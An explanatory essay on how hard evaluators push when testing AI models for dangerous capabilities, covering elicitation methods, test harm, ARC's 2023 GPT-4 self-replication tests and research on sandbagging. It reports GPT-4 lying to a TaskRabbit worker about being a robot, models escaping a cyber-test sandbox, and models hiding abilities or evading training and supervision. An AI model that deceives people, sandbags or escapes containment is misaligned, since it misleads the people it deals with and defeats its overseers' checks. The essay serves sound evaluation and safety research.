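# How hard to push when testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

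## What evaluators can turn up, and the two ways to go wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, even if it doesn't do so in ordinary use. The standard examples are breaking into computer systems and helping someone build a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a powerful new model, and so do outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government.

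*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists four decisions that depend on evaluation results: whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and with what restrictions, what to tell regulators and other outsiders, and how closely to guard the model against theft. Several developers tie some of these decisions to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they must have stronger safeguards.

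How dangerous an ability is depends on who would use it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply the centrifuges. The explanation may be useless to a lone amateur but quite useful to a state that already has an enrichment plant, so evaluators need to have a specific attacker in mind. They also usually can't test the dangerous task itself, so they use a proxy task, which is harmless but needs similar skills.

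### Why a failed test proves so little

If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, the evaluator knows that it can do at least that. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, lacked a tool that any attacker would have given it, run out of time, or received only half of its instructions because of a bug.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) bases its argument on the fact that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the evaluators brought out everything the model can do. Its best example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests on finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Then a project called Naptime gave the same model better software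 to work with, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

Elicitation is everything evaluators do to draw out a model's full ability, from better prompts to further training, and elicitation effort is how much of it they do. Under-elicitation is testing too lightly, so that the result understates the model's ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test showed and what the same model can do when someone tries harder. For GPT-4 Turbo on those flaws, the gap was 95 percentage points.

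Evaluators may examine a failure closely and still not know what it means. In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on a practice network built around industrial control systems, and the model did not complete it. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the run gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment. Across AISI's practice networks, the model's performance was also still improving when it reached the limit on how much work AISI allowed it.

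How strictly should one take the lower-bound argument? A failure after a great deal of effort is surely worth more than a failure after an afternoon's, and Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, give a formula for how much more. They put danger on a single scale. Let $y_t$ be the model's true level and $y^*$ the threshold it has crossed, and let $r(u)$ be the rate at which the tests detect danger at level $u$. The chance that the tests miss the crossing is then

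$$P(\text{miss}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If $r$ is constant, doubling it squares the chance of a miss, so 40% becomes 16%. Under this formula, more testing always lowers that chance but never brings it to zero. When an AI model has only just crossed the threshold, the integral covers a very short stretch, so even good tests will probably miss the crossing. This is one reason for a safety margin, a distance kept between a test result and a capability threshold to allow for the elicitation gap. The formula's weak point is that $r$ is usually hard to determine, as Bova and his co-authors concede.

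Barnett and Thiergart grant that, to guard against human misuse, it is enough for evaluators to be better than attackers at bringing out a model's dangerous abilities. This doesn't strictly require an upper bound on those abilities, and it is easier if evaluators have versions of the model that attackers can't get. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this standard, least of all against states. The argument also fails for a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human evaluator ever found. It might even hide them by sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on a test, either as its own strategy or because someone trained it to.

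### The settings

An evaluator who wants to try harder can increase at least seven things. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research estimating that such techniques can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power.

Changing the prompt takes the least effort. An evaluator can ask the model to plan, or to break a task into parts. The gains can be large and can go unnoticed for a long time. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that having it write out its reasoning step by step made it much better at some tasks.

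Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can act as an agent. A model that could otherwise only describe an attack can then type a command, read the error message and try something else. The jump from 5% to 71% came from scaffolding.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker often needs only one success. If a model solves a task one time in twenty, ten independent tries give it a 40% chance of solving it at least once. A checklist on the Effective Altruism Forum, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, therefore recommends many attempts wherever the imagined attacker could make them. A model can also make several attempts within one run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit revised answers on five sets of non-dangerous tasks, and scores rose by 6 to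 17 percentage points.

The reasoning budget is the amount of text a model may produce while working on a task, measured in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). AISI's budgets also count what the model reads. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens on short cyber tasks. With the smaller budget, the best models complete tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours four times out of five. With the larger budget, they reach the same success rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. A small budget affects long tasks most because the tokens run out before the work is done. No model succeeded on one practice network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

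Evaluators have no obvious point at which to stop raising the token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A single run at the 50 million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a thorough test is expensive because it includes many tasks and repeats. The gains also depend heavily on the subject. McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of almost 12 points on hard mathematics problems when they raised the budget tenfold, though it varied a lot between models. A far larger increase produced a gain of only 0.3 points on medical questions. AISI attributes the difference to extra text helping most where a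 model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

With internet access, an agent can look up documentation, download software and reach live systems. Real attackers' models would have this access, so a test without it may underestimate what those models can do. Internet access is also the test setting that most directly allows a mistake to affect people outside the test.

For capability tests, evaluators often switch off the safety classifier, a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests or outputs in the public product. The model itself has usually learned to refuse such requests too, so developers may give evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which answers everything. Removing these safeguards adds no knowledge to the model, but it keeps evaluators from mistaking refusals for ignorance. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures the effect of safeguards by multiplying the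 share of dangerous requests a model answers by its accuracy on a proxy test of the same subject. A model that gets 80% on the proxy test but answers only one dangerous request in twenty scores 4%, and the same model scores 80% once its refusals are removed.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen material or tasks, is the most powerful way to bring out hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough. They warn that the method may be unreliable when nobody can write good demonstrations, as when the model is better at the task than any human. Fine-tuning is still the standard for comparison. In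 *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94% to 101% of the ability missing from password-locked models with a different method, which they claim does as well as fine-tuning.

The most intensive kind of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at the dangerous task or something close to it. OpenAI used it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) to estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could get out of a model. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) points out that if a dangerous ability doesn't appear even after this training, the developer can make a stronger case that the model is safe. But it also notes that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries, so a model that recognised the purpose of the training might avoid trying the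 things that work.

Not every evaluator needs to push every setting to the maximum. A lone amateur can write clever prompts but can't retrain a model that sits on a company's servers. Someone who has stolen the model can retrain it, and so can anyone if the company has published it for download. Guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, give two further reasons for trying harder than the expected attacker. Nobody can predict what the many users of a popular product will discover, and active elicitation makes it harder for a developer to tweak a model so that it fails a particular test. METR advises sorting failures by cause. Evaluators should correct for refusals, bugs and wrong time limits, because these are easy to fix and have nothing to do with ability. Reasoning errors on hard technical points should count as real failures if they remain after an honest attempt to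 remove them. METR described this advice as informed guesswork that it had not tested by experiment.

### Two ways to go wrong

Under-elicitation leads to a release with too few safeguards. AISI gives a hypothetical case in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, which could put it over a threshold. A developer that ran only the smaller test would release the model with weaker filters than its own policy requires, and would probably guard it less carefully against theft too. Attackers may later try harder than the evaluators did. Token prices keep falling, so others will later be able to afford a run that only a rich attacker can afford at release, and the developer can't withdraw a model it has published for download.

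The other error is test harm, which is harm caused by the evaluation itself. It takes three forms, and the beginnings of all three appear in the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues.

The most direct risk in testing a model for dangerous capabilities is that it acts on the outside world. In the extreme case, a badly run test of whether a model can copy itself and spread could end with the model doing so. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber test had got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Evaluators guard against this with containment, the measures that keep a tested model from affecting anything outside the test. These are a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), limits on network access, and people or software watching the run live.

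A test can also create something dangerous that may leak, such as a model fine-tuned to be good at attacks. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish routine fine-tuning by known methods from work original enough to count as research, and compare the latter to "gain-of-function" research in virology, where scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Information can leak too. Anyone can train a model on a published set of dangerous test questions, and others can learn from a published success that a capability is possible. Barnett and Thiergart's remedy for misuse makes this problem worse. If a safety argument relies on evaluators having a version of the model that attackers lack, an attacker who steals that version can use it, and the argument no longer holds. They cite expert opinion that a determined state could already steal leading models.

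Finally, the method for raising capability can spread. A scaffold or training recipe that brings out a dangerous skill in one model is quite likely to work on similar ones, including models that anyone can download. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on dangerous-capability assessment as an area of shared interest, but notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". That concern conflicts with the usual scientific practice of publishing methods so that others can check them.

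### A small model of the trade-off

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. The author illustrates this below with a simple arithmetic model in which every number is invented.

$$\text{Expected loss} = m(e) \times D + h(e, c)$$

Here $e$ is elicitation effort, $c$ is containment, and $m$ is the chance that a dangerous ability exists and the test misses it. More effort lowers $m$. Such a miss causes damage $D$. Testing causes expected harm $h$, which rises with effort and falls with better containment.

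In this example, light, medium and heavy effort have a 40%, 15% and 5% chance, respectively, of missing a dangerous ability. Each step up cuts that chance to roughly a third, the kind of steady decline that Bova and colleagues' formula predicts. $D$ is 100, and the harm from testing is 0.5, 2 and 15 at the three levels of effort.

| Effort | Loss from misses | Test harm | Total | Total if test harm falls to a tenth |
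|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 40 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 40.05 |
| Medium | 15 | 2 | 17 | 15.2 |
| Heavy | 5 | 15 | 20 | 6.5 |

With the original numbers, medium effort is best. Going from medium to heavy reduces missed danger by 10 but adds 13 in test harm. Heavy effort becomes as good as medium once test harm falls by 23% across the board, and much better if test harm falls to a tenth. The two are also equal if containment stays the same but $D$ is 130 instead of 100. Light effort is best only if $D$ is below 6, meaning the ability wasn't very dangerous to begin with. So an evaluator with a good sandbox should push harder than one with a poor sandbox, even when testing the same model for the same threat.

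Using the single letter $c$ for containment somewhat overstates how much containment helps. A sandbox greatly reduces the risk of a model acting on the outside world, but it doesn't protect a fine-tuned model from theft or stop people from using a method that the evaluators have published. Cutting all of these risks to a tenth would also require tight security and leaving some methods unpublished.

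A larger omission is that a miss matters only if it changes a decision. If a developer will apply its strongest safeguards whatever the test shows, a missed ability does little extra damage. If the developer will release the model with light safeguards whatever the test shows, the damage occurs whether or not the evaluators find the ability. In both cases the first term no longer depends on effort, so heavier testing only adds test harm.

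The formula also assumes that more effort always gives a truer picture, but extra effort sometimes distorts the measurement. METR warns of evaluators who tune a scaffold so closely to their practice tasks that it does worse on new ones, and of models that have memorised the solutions from their training material. Longer runs can also hurt performance. On the medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a right answer and then abandon it. Help from the test itself is harder to judge. When those researchers told models whether each submitted answer was correct, repeated tries on a set of expert-knowledge questions added 25 points, against 9 without that feedback. Someone breaking into a computer gets similar feedback, because the break-in either works or it doesn't. Someone following written instructions for a biological weapon mostly doesn't, so a test that gives feedback may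 overstate how much the model could help that person. Such a false alarm leads to a delayed release or unnecessary safeguards, and the formula has no term for these harms.

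## The 2023 test of whether GPT-4 could survive on its own

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under human control. ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether the model could keep itself running without human help by earning money, renting servers and setting up copies of itself. The team ran similar tests on Claude, Anthropic's model. It made only a fairly light effort to draw out the models' abilities, but the tests still started a public argument about whether testing for dangerous abilities is itself dangerous.

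In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained why they tested this ability. She argued that most technologies need a human to decide to use them, which limits the damage, but a power-seeking model that runs without a human has no such limit. Her threshold was whether a model could plausibly copy itself "assuming no human resistance", so the team ignored the chance that people would notice the copies and shut them down.

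### How the tests ran

ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the commands it wrote and showed it the results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, GPT-4 could run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this system, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself more robust. The prompt explained the set-up and told the model its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down.

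The researchers first had GPT-4 write plans and judged whether they could work. Then they had it attempt individual steps, such as renting a new server with money from a cryptocurrency wallet. A researcher went through each task with the model, ran its commands on a real server and added the results to the prompt. ARC had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a human also acted as its browser. The model would write what to click, and the human would click it.

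When GPT-4 failed, the team tried to find out how close it had come to succeeding. Sometimes the model proposed several next steps and a researcher picked the best one. Other times a researcher corrected a mistake, such as an invented fact, to see whether the model then finished the task or got stuck somewhere else. Barnes calls some of this a set of hacks to make up for ARC being unable to fine-tune the model. The team guessed which errors further training would remove and corrected them by hand. This is a clever way to test the model harder, because it doesn't create a more dangerous model that somebody could steal. But a person can correct only the errors they notice, and can't do this for very long runs.

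ARC simulated most of the harmful steps. When the task was to trick someone into giving up a password, the target was a consenting friend or a staff member playing a role. For some illegal or dangerous steps, the researchers told the model it had succeeded and watched what it did next.

In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a real worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot. A researcher had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. An ARC researcher relayed all the messages, and so saw the lie before passing it on. ARC's rule was to take over if the model's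 instructions might give the worker a bad or frustrating experience, and evidently this lie didn't meet that threshold.

### What the failure showed

ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the overall task. Barnes said that it could write a detailed plan for tricking people by email but did the steps in the wrong order, and that it approached the job more like someone writing a blog post to warn potential victims. She was more impressed by how quickly it understood the complicated arrangement of servers and programs around it. She also thought models could already do many of the basic components of making money and copying themselves.

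OpenAI disclosed that ARC had not fine-tuned the model or seen the final version, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. Weakness in these areas had held the earlier versions back. The system card says that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model, but OpenAI released it without waiting for this. ARC's side also said that the tests did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities and were best seen as practice.

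Later that year the team published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), in which they built four agents and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. The researchers said these results gave little assurance about the next generation of models (they mention a hundredfold increase in effective computing power) unless someone tested those models partway through training. They also expected that fine-tuning the existing models could produce much more competent agents, even if the training wasn't aimed at self-copying.

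In the follow-up, ARC Evals found that the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an early version. The March test of an early version therefore understated what the public model could do, though in this case the gap was too small to change the conclusion.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Critics objected online as soon as they read the system card. One pointed out that scientists who find a new pathogen don't infect people to see whether it is dangerous. Others compared the tests to gain-of-function research. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a forum post, quotes a definition of the biological kind as research that genetically alters an organism in a way that may enhance its functions, such as how easily it spreads or which species it can infect. The example is influenza B, which infects only humans and harbour seals. Giving it a mutation that lets it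 infect rabbits would be a gain-of-function experiment, and might show which genes determine what the virus can infect. The worry is that an altered virus could escape and cause the kind of outbreak the research was meant to prevent.

*Improving the safety of AI evals* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) probably makes the best case for applying this worry to AI. Evaluators add prompts, tools and new systems for the model to interact with, so the thing they test is partly new, though they may believe they are only studying an existing model. An airport that stages a mock attack can trust its own testers not to exploit the holes they find, but nobody can assume this about a model instructed to escape. GPT-4 with a server, some money and the goal of gaining power fits this description well. The test also concerned its ability to copy itself, the same ability that makes a leaked virus so much worse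 than a chemical spill.

The comparison is much weaker for what ARC changed, because ARC wrote a prompt and a program but altered nothing inside the model. Biology has no real equivalent, since instructions can't make influenza B infect rabbits. Once GPT-4 was public, anyone could write a similar prompt and program. Shevlane and colleagues reserve the comparison for original work on training dangerous models.

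GPT-4 also stayed on OpenAI's servers. ARC never had the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it could not have leaked them by accident. Unlike a virus that escapes from a laboratory, an agent that escaped from ARC would still have needed an account that OpenAI could close, unless it also stole the weights or switched to another model.

One defender of the tests argued that thousands of less careful people, at OpenAI and among its early customers, had already used GPT-4, so giving it to ARC was like moving a virus from a wet market to a high-security laboratory. A critic replied that no such laboratory would use ordinary cloud servers and people who didn't know they were part of an experiment. Both seem right, because the defender was comparing ARC's precautions with OpenAI's, while the critic was comparing them with those used in virology.

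Fine-tuning would make the analogy much closer because it changes the model itself and, if outsiders can't do the same training, creates a model that would not otherwise exist. OpenAI later did this deliberately with its own open model.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, answered the critics in March 2023. He agreed that ARC had to handle the risk from "gain-of-function-like research" carefully, and he expected it to seek more outside input on the trade-offs. But given how ARC had run the test and that OpenAI planned to deploy the model, he thought the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than deploying the model was, and even less likely than training GPT-5 was.

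He also wrote that, at that point, the risk of underestimating models and "walking into danger" seemed much larger than the risk of an accident during evaluations. He suspected that careful evaluators could make the ratio between the two risks very extreme if they actually did the work. Care would matter more with more intelligent models and with riskier methods such as fine-tuning.

In the previous section's simple model, this means that the loss from missed dangers is far larger than the harm from testing. That was very plausible in 2023, but it isn't enough to justify any particular test. A test is worth running only if it reduces the expected loss from missed dangers by more than the harm it is expected to cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected loss is 100 and the expected harm from a test is 1. A test that reduces the loss to 90 is worth running, but one that reduces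 it only to 99.5 isn't.

ARC's test may well have been closer to the second kind if one counts only what it revealed about GPT-4, since the evidence was weak and OpenAI released a version ARC had not tested. The better defence is that evaluators learned to run such tests by practising on a model too weak to cause a disaster, and they would need that skill when models became stronger.

Christiano's comparison also covers only accidents. He co-wrote the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which lists hazards that arise even if every test runs safely. A developer that sees a rival's results may learn that it is behind and cut back on safety work to catch up. Researchers may train models to pass known tests without making them safer, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They suggest that evaluators keep some tests private. Developers could tell each other promptly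 about a model that behaves in unintended ways, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold. Shevlane and colleagues recommend safety protocols for harm during the test itself, including distress to people like the TaskRabbit worker.

The most notable side effect of ARC's test came from publishing it. The developer of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model track and work through subtasks, said that the system card's description of the tests had inspired him. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* reports this and adds that something similar would probably have appeared soon anyway, since LangChain, a comparable tool, had been developed independently. Even so, the team removed full transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses from the follow-up study. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall,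 but some reviewers had serious concerns, and it chose caution.

### What the argument depends on

Christiano's argument is easiest to accept when the model is weak, as GPT-4 was, but evaluators run the test to find out whether the model is weak. ARC Evals admitted that an agent that understood its situation well enough might take harmful actions that looked innocent to a supervisor, but said its evaluations strongly indicated that the agents it tested couldn't do this. Evaluators get that evidence only by running the test, so it can't show that the first test of a new model will be safe.

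Barnes wanted developers to scale up in fairly small steps, with a check at each one. The result for one model gives evaluators some idea of how much containment the next one needs. This works only if abilities don't jump between steps and the last test didn't miss much. So under-elicitation can also increase the harm from later tests, because evaluators who have underestimated one model will probably contain the next one too loosely.

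Human supervision has its own limits. A critic of the 2023 tests asked what would happen if the model wrote code in a language that the researcher couldn't read. In the follow-up study, a person approved every action on the web, but the team sometimes let several routine steps run without approval. After the earlier TaskRabbit test, the team also began requiring experimenters to stop a run if the agent was about to interact with someone who hadn't consented. This kind of supervision is practical when a researcher is working through a task by hand, but not for the runs of up to 50 million tokens that AISI later used, where software would have to do most of the watching.

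The premise that the model will be deployed anyway causes the most problems. If the public will soon have the model whatever the test finds, a careful test adds little risk, but at best it can only warn people. If a bad result can stop the release, the evaluators may be testing a model that would otherwise have stayed contained, and they can no longer defend the test by pointing to a riskier deployment. Barnes wanted labs to pass an evaluation before they built a much larger model, because use inside the lab could be almost as risky as a public release. Under such a rule, the test would often come before any deployment.

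Barnes partly accepted this. She was less worried about tests that were no more dangerous than what everyone else was doing with the models, but she saw that her team might become "the main people fine-tuning for nefariousness". She said the team was setting up an oversight board and would have to justify experiments to it before running them. Mckernon and Shovelain propose starting with a cooperative model and a friendly request to escape, and moving towards hostile goals only once testers can learn nothing more that way. They concede that a weak model may not try to escape at all without the hostile goal, which is perhaps a reason to use the kind of prompt ARC did.

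Barnes also suggested looking for harmless equivalents. For instance, to study whether safety training removes hidden bad behaviour, researchers could train a model to make snide remarks in its private reasoning instead of training it to plot. ARC had already used a proxy task for self-copying when it asked GPT-4 to set up an open-source language model on a new server. This takes many of the same skills as self-copying, but if the model succeeds, it has only set up a program that anyone could download.

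## Experiments on how much a light test misses

In 2023, ARC's researchers corrected GPT-4's mistakes by hand, guessing which ones further training would remove. The same team, by then called METR, tried to measure this in a March 2024 study of how much an AI agent improves when people keep working on it after its initial training.

### METR's study of GPT-4

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers and hard science questions that the agent could research online. Most were unrelated to dangerous capabilities, but METR hoped that gains on them would give some evidence about gains on dangerous tasks.

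The weakest agent used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained on text but not yet taught to follow instructions, with a simple scaffold for running commands. METR then put two later versions, which had further training, into the same scaffold. It kept the newer of these, from June 2023, and improved the scaffold with better prompts and more tools. At each step, its most elaborate agent generated eight possible actions and took the one that a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, scored highest.

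The raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June version on 30%. Using unrounded scores, METR puts the gain from OpenAI's training at 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on the scaffold raised the score from 30% to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points, so if the two are independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points.

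METR concluded that evaluators should train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it. More tentatively, it concluded that once a company has done this training competently, outsiders can't easily make the model much more capable. Outsiders can also easily make a model perform worse, as when two open-source agents, Auto-GPT and one built on LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent using the same model.

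METR spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the raw model, so the figure for OpenAI's training may be too high. The figure for METR's own work may be too low, because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited public service and left out many obvious techniques. The choice of tasks is probably a bigger problem, because OpenAI had presumably trained GPT-4 on similar work and already made the easy gains. Larger gains may have remained on dangerous tasks that no company had trained for. GPT-4 Turbo's jump with the Naptime scaffold suggests that this can happen.

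### From failures to a safety margin

METR's guidelines, published with the study, describe how to estimate what a determined team could get out of a model without doing all of that team's work. In *Resources*, METR hopes that a small, experienced team could follow the guidelines within a month.

Evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. If several versions of the model exist, they use the one that scores highest. Then they practise on development tasks kept separate from the final test. They try to find and remove the most important causes of failure, stopping when they have dealt with every major type, or when they have dealt with the top five and new ones keep appearing.

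After the final test, evaluators read the failed runs and sort them. METR calls a failure "spurious" if any competent team could fix it in a way that works across tasks. Examples are a refusal, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. Evaluators can fix the fault and run the task again, correct the run by hand and let it continue, or count it as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix and still count as failures. "Tradeoffs" fall in between, because a fix would help on one task but hurt on others. For instance, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators may correct tradeoffs in the final test, or work on them beforehand and accept what remains.

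An evaluator who wants a low score could abuse this procedure by calling every failure real. METR therefore suggests that an outsider check the transcripts, and it treats a score that falls a lot after reruns as a sign of cheating. Evaluators can also try the method on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure reveals the hidden ability. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, but they needn't rule out that someone who tried a hundred strategies would find one that works. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score.

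The last step is the safety margin, which has to cover later improvements by the developer as well as work by outsiders, especially if someone steals the model. METR (2024) says the protocol that includes the margin tries to avoid being overly conservative, so the margin can't be huge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's threshold is a score of 50% and its model scores 30%. If the developer has already trained the model well as an agent, METR's study suggests a margin of 8 points, or 16 to be careful, and the model stays below the threshold with either margin. If the developer tested a raw model, a margin of 26 points puts it over the threshold.

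METR later tried the method on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, with a simple scaffold and 77 tasks. Annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs, so about half looked fixable without task-specific work. The most common type was bad reasoning, with 43 cases. In 18 cases the agent submitted an answer long before it had enough information.

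METR then tested whether one kind of fault was fixable. In ten failed runs, the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. The researchers rewound each run to that point, had the model produce several alternative actions, and continued with the first one that didn't contain the fault. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six got stuck repeating the same action. A scaffold could probably make this correction automatically, because GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, identified the fault in all 20 examples that METR showed it.

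If four in ten of all the spurious failures had turned into successes, the original test would have missed about 31 successes among its 152 failures. This estimate is rough because METR picked one of the faults it thought easiest to fix, which makes the rate too high, but fixed only one fault per run, which makes it too low. Nobody can check the classification either, because nobody knows what GPT-4o could do at its best.

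### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can measure how much a test misses by using password-locked models, which show their full ability only when given a password. They measure that ability with the password, then see how much of it each method recovers without it.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, ICML 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers tested these methods on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and on programming problems. They used ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind made by "circuit-breaking", which scrambles the model's internal activity when the password is missing.

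On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, or writing the first words of the model's answer, could be enough. Steering failed. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' hidden ability. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a program needs many correct words in a row and the lock acts on every one. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and found that combining methods seemed to help.

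An evaluator who tests only with questions could therefore greatly overestimate how well prompting works. They might recover all of a model's hidden knowledge with five examples, then reasonably but wrongly expect the same method to reveal whether the model can write attack software.

However, fine-tuning doesn't always work best. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports accuracy for four locked versions of Mistral, a small open model. The table shows the results as rounded percentages. Here "light" fine-tuning adjusts a small set of added numbers, and "full" fine-tuning adjusts the whole model.

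| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Light fine-tuning | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |

On both password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked far better than either kind of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results also varied between repeats by as much as 17 points either way, which suggests that success depends heavily on how the training goes. An evaluator who fine-tunes once, badly, may get a lower score than one who writes a good prompt, so it makes sense to try both and take the higher score.

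### Finding sandbagging and removing it

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were locked, but real evaluators wouldn't. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested that situation with two teams. A red team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests. The rest were harmless, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

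The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It still classified only two correctly, but training exposed the sandbagger it had missed.

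Training worked much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task brought every sandbagging model up to its full ability. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This may not matter much for a dangerous-capability evaluation, since the evaluator mainly wants to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they suspect it.

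The demonstration had to come from a task on which the model was sandbagging. When the researchers trained a model on other tasks, which they did only after the game, the hidden ability stayed hidden. General training to stop refusals didn't reveal hidden abilities either. An evaluator who fears that a model is hiding a skill in one area of biology therefore needs a correct worked example from that area.

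In all these experiments, researchers built the locks that hid the models' abilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model's ability may be easier to recover than that of a model that underperforms because of its own goals. On the other hand, a model that has to reason its way to sandbagging may reveal that it is doing so in its written reasoning, while the locked models did not need to reason in order to underperform.

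### The price of the best method

Fine-tuning is the most trustworthy method of elicitation, but it produces a more dangerous model, one that shows the dangerous ability to anyone who asks. Prompting produces only a transcript and a prompt. Patching failed runs by hand doesn't create a new model either, but evaluators have nothing to patch if the model never shows the ability.

How much more dangerous the fine-tuned model is than the original depends on how much work went into training it. If one demonstration unlocks an ability, a thief who took the original model could do the same in an afternoon, so taking the evaluator's copy would save very little work. Taking a model that specialists had trained for weeks on expert material would save a lot. The improvement in harmless models also suggests that training can add some ability as well as reveal it, so an evaluator can't assume that the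 fine-tuned model has only the abilities it had before.

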